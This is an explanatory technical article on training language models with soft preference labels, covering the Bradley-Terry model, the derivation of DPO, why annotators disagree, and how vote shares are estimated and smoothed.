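# Soft preference labels: training language models on ambiguous human comparisons

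## How a comparison between two answers becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, and then usually on examples of good answers. In a later stage, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like the one marked. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

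Most preference datasets record which answer won each comparison, but not how clearly it won. This kind of record is called a hard label. A soft preference label instead gives the probability that one answer is preferred over the other. The case for soft labels depends on how the standard training mathematics treats hard labels, so the mathematics comes first.

As a running example, suppose ten annotators compare two answers to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. Answer y₁ is two plain sentences, and answer y₂ is a longer account of how air scatters light. Seven annotators choose y₁ and three choose y₂.

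Splits like this are common. With a 70 to 30 split, two annotators picked at random would agree about the pair 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers comparing machine-written summaries of forum posts agreed with each other 65% of the time on one set of comparisons and 87% on another, where one system was much weaker. If every pair in the first set were equally ambiguous, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23.

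### Scores behind the votes

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired contests. Each answer has a hidden strength s, and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is its share of the total:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Strengths of 7 and 3 give 0.7, and so do 70 and 30. Only the ratio counts. It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, r = log s, which can take any value. The same formula then becomes

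P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a probability of 0.7 requires a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which is the log-odds of 0.7. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

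*From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are really single numbers. Giving each answer a single score does not restrict the model on one pair, because some difference in scores will reproduce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. But one set of scores may not fit many pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says the assumption can fail when preferences are circular or when annotators want different things.

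In classic RLHF the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers often build it from the language model itself by adding a final layer. They then adjust it to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which means minimising

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

averaged over the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, calls this the canonical way to obtain a reward model.

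The second stage trains the language model, now called the policy and written π, to earn high reward. Reward alone is a dangerous target. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and a policy chasing its score can drift into text that it misjudges, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref:

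maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. The setting β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### Deriving DPO

Running both stages takes a lot of work because the second has to generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same theoretical optimum with one loss on a fixed set of comparisons. The derivation has three steps.

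The first is to solve the objective exactly. Written out, it is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by β and changing the sign makes it a quantity to minimise:

average of log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. It would be one if that expression summed to 1 over all answers. It does not, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that, and Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

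π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write y₁ and y₂, and their rewards differ by 0.85. With β = 1, the best policy writes them in the ratio 7 to 3. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments and the value for the running example, it raises that ratio to the tenth power and writes y₁ about 4,800 times as often as y₂. A 70% preference among annotators therefore does not mean that the policy should produce the first answer 70% of the time. The change to each token (a word or piece of a word) is small, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Across two answers of 200 tokens each, a factor of 4,800 comes to about 2%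 per token.

The formula has a practical defect. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to add up. The second move is to turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction.

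The last move is to put the policy under training in the place of π_opt. Three symbols keep the result short:

- h = log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)], the log-ratio difference. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the first answer than of the second.
- m = βh, the margin: the difference in reward that the policy implicitly assigns to the two answers.
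- q = σ(m), the predicted preference: the policy's implied probability that an annotator chooses the first answer.

When the dataset records y₁ as the winner, the DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ(m) = −log q

Notation varies between papers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses τ for β, and some other papers include β in h.

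Suppose the reference model gives y₁ a log-probability of −120 and y₂ one of −115, and after some training the policy gives them −118 and −121. The first has risen by 2 and the second has fallen by 6, so h = 8, m = 0.8 and q = 0.69. A policy that gave them −124 and −127 would have made both answers less probable, but h would still be 8. The loss would also be the same, because it depends only on this gap. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows this in a real run on a small model, Olmo 1B, where the margin widens while the winning answer's log-probability can still fall.

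DPO became popular because it is simple. Lambert finds it in the recipes of several recent open models, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, usually with another language model supplying the comparisons. Lambert also thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Its main advantage for soft labels is that a label affects the policy only through one number, m.

### A hard label has no finite target

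How a pair moves the policy depends on the slope of the loss. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − q). Since m is β times a difference of log-probabilities, and the reference model is frozen, one training step moves the policy in proportion to

β × (1 − q) × [direction that raises log π(y₁|x) − direction that raises log π(y₂|x)]

The factor 1 − q is the gradient weight. It is near 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, one half at the start of training (when the policy and reference model are identical), and small once the policy confidently ranks the pair correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raised the probability of winners and lowered that of losers without this weight, the summaries trailed off into a single word repeated dozens of times.

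For β = 0.1 and a recorded win for y₁, the numbers run as follows.

| Margin m | Log-ratio difference h | Predicted preference q | Loss −log q | Gradient weight 1 − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With a hard label, the loss decreases down the column but stays above zero at any finite margin. In the second row, the policy's prediction already matches the vote of the ten annotators, but the weight is still 0.30, so training keeps increasing the margin.

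Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If y₁ always beats y₂, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then never writes y₂, whatever the value of β, the setting that should keep the policy near the reference model. The same thing can happen when a preference only looks certain in the data. An answer that 80% of people prefer will win all of three independent votes about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the dataset then shows a unanimous preference. The logarithmic scale makes the problem worse, because raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9957 is worth as much reward as raising one from 0.5 to 0.7.

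Actual training runs stop long before the margin reaches infinity. By m = 5 the gradient weight is about a seventieth of its starting value, and developers can stop early. But the margin at which a run ends then depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the effect of other pairs on the same parameters, rather than on the vote. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less because its reward model tends to underfit, which keeps scores moderate, and that DPO loses this accidental protection. They support this with a proof and some very small simulated problems, which establish the mechanism but not how much harm it does in a large language model. Separate reward models can have the same problem. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preferences converging to 1 as a common failure of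 Bradley-Terry reward models.

### What the record of a win leaves out

If the dataset stores the majority verdict, the running example is recorded as "y₁ won", just as it would be after a ten-to-nothing vote. The two pairs therefore get the same loss and the same gradient weight at any given margin. The literal optimum is a policy that never writes the answer that three people in ten preferred.

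Majority voting causes this problem more than the loss does, because it discards the three minority votes. If the dataset kept all ten votes as separate comparisons, seven would push the margin up and three would push it down, and the two effects would balance at a finite margin.

If only one vote is collected per pair, which is cheaper, the longer answer would be the recorded winner in about three in ten pairs like this one. A model that could not tell these pairs apart would have to predict a probability near 0.7 for the shorter answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that, where Bradley-Terry holds, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. But language models can tell the pairs apart, because the space of prompts and answers is so large that almost every pair is unique. A big network can therefore learn each recorded winner individually, including those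 that won by chance.

### Soft labels

A soft label, written p̂, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the first answer, y₁, is preferred to the second, y₂. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives this definition for DPO-style training and describes the simplest way to obtain the estimate: ask M people, score each choice of y₁ as 1 and each choice of y₂ as 0, and take the average. In the running example, the average is 7/10. The paper always lists the favoured answer first, so its p̂ is never below 0.5. This ordering loses no information, because swapping the two answers simply changes p̂ to 1 − p̂.

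Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability over the choice of annotator. Under this definition, 0.7 is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y₁. Each of the ten annotators may have been quite sure, so p̂ = 0.7 does not mean that y₁ is slightly better. We also cannot tell from p̂ alone whether a dissenting vote was careless or reflects a real difference in taste.

Storing a comparison as a distribution is older than RLHF for language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgements of pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. For each pair the dataset held a distribution over the two clips. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and "equally good" put half on each. If the annotator could not compare the clips, the pair was left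 out. The reward model then minimised a cross-entropy loss, which in this report's notation is

−[p̂ log q + (1 − p̂) log(1 − q)]

with q here standing for the reward model's predicted preference. With p̂ = 1 this reduces to the hard-label loss above, so the formula had room for 0.7 from the beginning. The data did not, because each judgement could only become 0, ½ or 1.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. A predicted preference of q then becomes 0.9q + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss from a single absurd label is therefore at most about 3 (−log 0.05), where before it had no upper limit. A clear win still sets no finite target for the gap between the two rewards, but the loss flattens out sooner as the gap grows.

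*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still uses the half-and-half rule. It converts the individual annotations in three public datasets, HelpSteer2, MultiPref and HelpSteer3, into soft labels by counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. Under this rule, six votes for y₁, two for y₂ and two ties give 0.7, the same label as in the running example, although the opinions behind it are quite different. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), when annotators disagree it is still more common to settle on a single hard label than to use a soft one. The paper also cites several settings where keeping the distribution of annotations improved a model's predictions.

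Methods that improve on a binary win label either fit the policy's predicted preference to p̂, scale each pair's update by p̂, or model ties and labelling errors explicitly. Which method suits a dataset depends a lot on why its annotators disagreed.

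## Why annotators disagree, and how to tell error from taste

In the running example, three of the ten annotators chose the longer account of why the sky is blue. They may have skimmed the answers and clicked the wrong one, thought the answers about equally good and picked almost at random, or wanted the physics. The soft label is 0.7 in every case, but the developer should handle each one differently. The developer would want to remove votes cast by mistake. If the answers are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the policy writes. If people want different things, the developer has to decide whose wishes the model will follow, or train it to ask.

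### What a vote share leaves open

The problem is plainest at p̂ = 0.5, which fits a population that is indifferent and also one divided into two camps that feel strongly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much a vote share leaves open. They score a choice of y₁ as +1, a choice of y₂ as −1 and no preference as 0, and they assume that an annotator who has no preference but must choose tosses a fair coin. Two quantities then lie behind the share:

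- τ, the persistent disagreement: the variance, from one annotator to another, of each annotator's own average answer.
- α, the probability that an annotator would choose neither answer if the form allowed it.

If each annotator votes once, anonymously, the votes determine the share for y₁ but barely constrain τ and α. At a share of 0.5, τ and α can take any values that add up to 1 or less. If both are zero, every annotator is torn and might answer differently tomorrow. If τ = 1, half the annotators would always choose y₁ and the other half always y₂. If α = 1, nobody has a preference and everyone votes at random. Recruiting more annotators does not distinguish these cases, because they all produce the same split of votes.

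A lopsided vote narrows the range only slightly. With a 70 to 30 vote, τ can still be as high as 0.84 and α as high as 0.6. For example, if 40% of people firmly prefer y₁ and the other 60% don't care and pick at random, y₁ will still get about 70% of the votes.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss, cannot reliably recover how much the rewards behind the votes vary between people unless the data record who gave each label. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that, unless people's preferences have a special structure, a standard measure of divisiveness also requires knowing what they choose from sets of three, however many pairs they vote on.

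Carelessness can produce the same numbers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model a chatbot user who compares two answers with a degree of attention η between 0 and 1:

P(user chooses y₁) = ½ + η(p − ½)

Here p is the probability that a user paying full attention chooses y₁. An attentive user (η = 1) with p = 0.6 and a careless one (η = 0.2) with p = 1 both choose y₁ 60% of the time. In the running example, everyone might prefer y₁ on a careful reading and still split 70 to 30 at an attention level of 0.4.

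### What people disagree about in practice

Until recently, public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or gave only the combined verdict, so outsiders could not study the disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations behind two such datasets. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four annotators judged each pair, choosing a tie or a winner and saying whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

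They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had recorded only ties or slight preferences. By this count, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted Cohen's κ, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The definition of diverging excludes pairs that all the annotators found close, so the analysis of why annotators disagree leaves out many cases of nearly equal quality.

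To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then tested the list by coding 50 new pairs from each dataset, and agreed moderately well (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
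| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
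| Errors in an answer, such as false statements | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and it is also the difference between the two answers about the sky. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and how annotators interpret a vague prompt play a part in over 75% of them.

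This is good evidence that split pairs usually give people something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that annotators rarely make mistakes. A coder can't detect a wrong click from the text of the answers, and one who looks for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, because two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout. Even the last row of the table covers errors in the answers themselves, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did.

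### Reward models on divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models predict weaker preferences on divisive pairs. For each dataset, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and trained one version on majority verdicts and another on all the votes, with each vote as a separate example. They then measured how strongly each model favoured its higher-scored answer on held-out pairs. For the Bradley-Terry models, this measure is a probability, where 0.5 means indifference. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the 1-to-5 scores, and the measure is the difference in points between the two answers' predicted scores.

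| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes | Regression, majority | Regression, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |

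The models trained on majority verdicts favoured one answer about as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. The "all votes" columns are more relevant to soft labels, because training on each vote separately has the same effect as training on a soft label equal to the share of votes for an answer. Training on every vote made the predictions milder on both kinds of pair. In MultiPref, the figures were 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for diverging pairs.

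When four votes split, the majority can be at most three to one, so 0.663 is not obviously too confident for a diverging pair. The clearer problem is that pairs without dissent scored barely higher. Only the agreed ties stood out. In this experiment, training on soft targets did not teach a reward model to recognise divisive pairs it had not seen.

Language models acting as judges also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed, even though they could declare a tie. In MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

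A reward model with one score per answer can express a 50 to 50 split only as two equal scores, whether the annotators are indifferent or at odds. The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose predicts a normal distribution for each answer's reward, with a mean and a variance that reflect how annotators differ. The difference between the two rewards is then normal too. Its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is

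v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances for the two answers and ρ is the correlation between their rewards. During training, ρ equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, times a tuned constant, since people tend to score similar answers alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. This gives the model a probability g for each of the five possible labels. The loss is the KL divergence between the labels the annotators gave and those probabilities:

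Σ f log(f / g)

where f is the share of annotators who gave a label and the sum runs over all five.

When the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers. Both cases have a soft label of 0.5, but this loss can distinguish them because annotators could record ties and degrees of preference. For HelpSteer2, a second design predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and treats an answer as divisive when 1 and 5 are both likely.

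Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each method identifies divisive pairs. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they ranked a pair as more divisive the closer its two answers' scores were. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts to 0.615 for the mean-and-variance model. Both models picked the preferred answer 66% of the time. On HelpSteer2, AUROC rose from 0.489 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes to 0.648 for the model that predicts scores, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

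The paper reports gains of 0.16, but part of each comes from comparing the method with a baseline that did worse than guessing. Compared with Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model that scored 0.494 on MultiPref, the gain on that dataset would be 0.12. The method's score there, 0.615, means that its ranking is wrong nearly four times in ten, so it can help sort a large dataset for review but cannot determine why annotators disagreed on a single comparison.

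Zhang and colleagues used it this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real user requests. They ranked the prompts by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same annotator is the most direct way to find lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

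(disagreement between different annotators) − (disagreement of annotators with themselves) = τ / 2

In the running example, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators reverse their own answers 20% of the time, the remaining 22 percentage points, or about half of the disagreement, reflect stable differences between people. All of the disagreement would be stable if annotators never reversed their answers, and none of it would be if they did so 42% of the time.

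The formula assumes that, for a given annotator, the second answer is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are, so it helps to wait a few days before asking again and to swap the order of the responses. The method is also impractical for single pairs. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,800 repeats to classify one pair with 95% confidence when τ and α each lie 0.2 from the cut-off, and they tested it only on simulated data. But the gap can be averaged over many pairs, so a few hundred repeats could show whether disagreement about, say, creative writing is mostly lasting.

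The little evidence on chatbot answers suggests that people often change their judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged a total of 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged them again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Still, 68% is close to the 65% agreement between different volunteers that Rafailov and colleagues reported for summaries. The tasks differ, but agreement at that level between people does not prove that their tastes differ.

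A much larger study found steadier answers on a different kind of question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to have changed their minds, for instance when they came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Averaging their answers over time would treat a considered revision as noise.

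Carelessness and near-equality both make people switch their answers when a comparison is repeated, but clear pairs help tell them apart. An attentive person should switch only on close pairs, while a careless person will also switch on clear ones. The kidney study fits the attentive pattern. In the chatbot study, about a quarter of the "much better" verdicts had changed three days later, which near-equality does not easily explain.

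Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' ratings express no preference. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated near-identical exchanges. Of these ratings, 20% (136 of 683) differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a plain reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Among 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, they judged that 25 came from people with no real opinion and 14 from people who had weighed different considerations each time. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced to someone one day and evasive the next.

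Inconsistent annotators may also rate systematically higher or lower than others. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If careless annotators chose by a fair coin toss, as in Cai and Li's model, they would only pull a vote towards 50 to 50. The scale's upper limit could explain part of the gap, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

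High consistency does not prove a difference in taste either. Two annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that clearer instructions are the remedy in that case. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Their ratings never changed by more than one point when a pair was repeated with the order reversed, but agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

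### Ties, reasons and habits

Letting annotators declare a tie gives a direct estimate of α. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were "about the same", and a forced choice would have recorded each of those as a preference for one answer. A tie can still mean several things, including that the annotator found the answers impossible to compare.

Asking annotators to explain their labels can expose mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled examples and explained their labels, then judged in a second round whether each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation. If at least one did, the label counted as legitimate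 variation, even if only a minority had chosen it. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models instead of annotators to write and check the explanations.

However, people's reasons are less reliable than they sound. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A sensible explanation therefore does not show that the annotator chose for that reason, or even meant to choose that answer. A second round after a delay, as in *VariErr NLI*, is a stricter test, but a reason made up on the spot could still pass it.

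The remaining check needs no repeats, only a record of who cast each vote. If the three annotators who chose the long account of the sky also choose long answers elsewhere, the split follows the annotator, and taste is the likely cause. If each of them usually sides with the majority and the dissenters change from pair to pair, the cause is more likely to lie in the pair or in chance. A regression can separate the two:

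log-odds of choosing the longer answer = average lean + effect of this pair + effect of this annotator

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fits a model of this form to votes comparing stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models on several qualities. The annotator effects varied more than the pair effects in 12 of 18 analyses, so the votes usually depended more on the annotator than on the pair of stories.

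Differences between annotators' ratings can overstate how much they would disagree in comparisons. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), where every annotator rated every item, annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors and item difficulty for 7.3%. But an annotator who is generous to everything raises both answers' ratings equally, so that part of the variance disappears when the same person compares the two.

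These checks require several votes from each person, and large public collections often lack them. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Without such checks, a developer has to assume why annotators disagree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, for example, assume that each pair has one true preference and estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match it. This method would rate people as unreliable if they consistently prefer longer answers than the majority does.

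## Estimating a soft label from votes, ratings and model judgements

A vote share is only an estimate of the true probability p, because it depends on who happened to vote. If M annotators vote independently, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / M)

In the running example, seven votes out of ten give a soft label of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14. Three votes out of four give 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.22, so the true split could easily be close to even or close to unanimous. The standard error falls slowly as votes are added, and reaching 0.05 on a 70 to 30 pair takes 84 votes.

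The formula fails when the vote is unanimous. If an answer wins all four votes, p̂ = 1 and the apparent error is zero, yet an answer that 70% of people prefer wins all four votes 24% of the time. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so this soft label, like a hard one, has no finite target.

The usual remedy is to begin with a prior, an assumption about which values of p are likely before anyone votes. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k votes out of M for y₁, the average of the values still plausible is

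p̂ = (k + 1) / (M + 2)

which amounts to adding one imaginary vote for each answer.

| Votes for y₁ | Vote share | Log-odds of share | Smoothed p̂ | Log-odds of smoothed p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | infinite | 0.83 (5/6) | 1.61 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | infinite | 0.92 | 2.40 |

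The first three rows have the same label, although ten votes are much better evidence than one. A soft label is only a best estimate of the split, so developers also have to store the number of votes if they want to know how good the estimate is.

The uniform prior is an assumption, and it smooths too little if most pairs in a dataset are close. Adding four imaginary votes for each answer instead of one would turn a vote of four out of four into a label of 0.67. A developer can choose the number of imaginary votes by hiding one real vote from each pair and checking which number gives the best predictions of the hidden votes.

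Listing the favoured answer first, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* does, can also make p̂ too high on average if the same few votes decide both the order and the label. Suppose people are evenly split and four of them vote. The majority share is 1 with probability 1/8, 0.75 with probability 1/2 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, so it averages 0.69. A dataset of only evenly split pairs would therefore seem to contain many clear preferences.

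### More votes or more pairs

A developer who can collect 10,000 votes could get one vote on each of 10,000 pairs or ten on each of 1,000. One vote per pair is better for learning something that holds across pairs, such as how often people prefer the longer answer. If the probability that a person prefers the longer answer averages 0.5 and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate of the average has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 pairs and 0.8 with 1,000.

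Collecting several votes on each comparison leaves fewer labels decided by chance for a large model to memorise. It also lets researchers check why annotators disagree, and it avoids the cost of writing new prompts and answers.

Little direct evidence shows which effect is larger for preference data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to state the probability that people would prefer one answer over another. One version learned from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and the other from 50,000 pairs with one vote each. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the mean squared error against held-out vote shares was 0.097 with ten votes per pair and 0.076 with one. They concluded that collecting single votes on many pairs is a more efficient way to spend a labelling budget than collecting several votes on fewer pairs.

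The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of votes, though. The ten-vote models were trained to imitate the vote share written as text, while the single-vote models were trained by reinforcement with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. With a logarithmic reward instead, the single-vote version of Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly worse than its ten-vote counterpart (0.119 against 0.114). The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, which may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

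In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied human votes on the emotions expressed in conversations and measured how much each extra vote on an item improved the prediction of another annotator's vote on it. In three datasets, the second extra vote improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. If preference votes follow the same pattern, a second or third vote on a pair is worth considering, but a tenth usually isn't, except on a small set of pairs kept for checking the labels.

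### Annotators who are not equally reliable

A vote share counts every annotator equally. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to record each label given each possible true label. The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent of one another given the true label (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

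Neither the true labels nor the matrices are known, so expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating the two, starting from a rough guess such as the majority verdicts. The expectation step uses the current matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every pair. The maximisation step re-estimates each matrix by counting how often the annotator recorded each label, weighting every pair by those probabilities. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, though the result may be only a local optimum.

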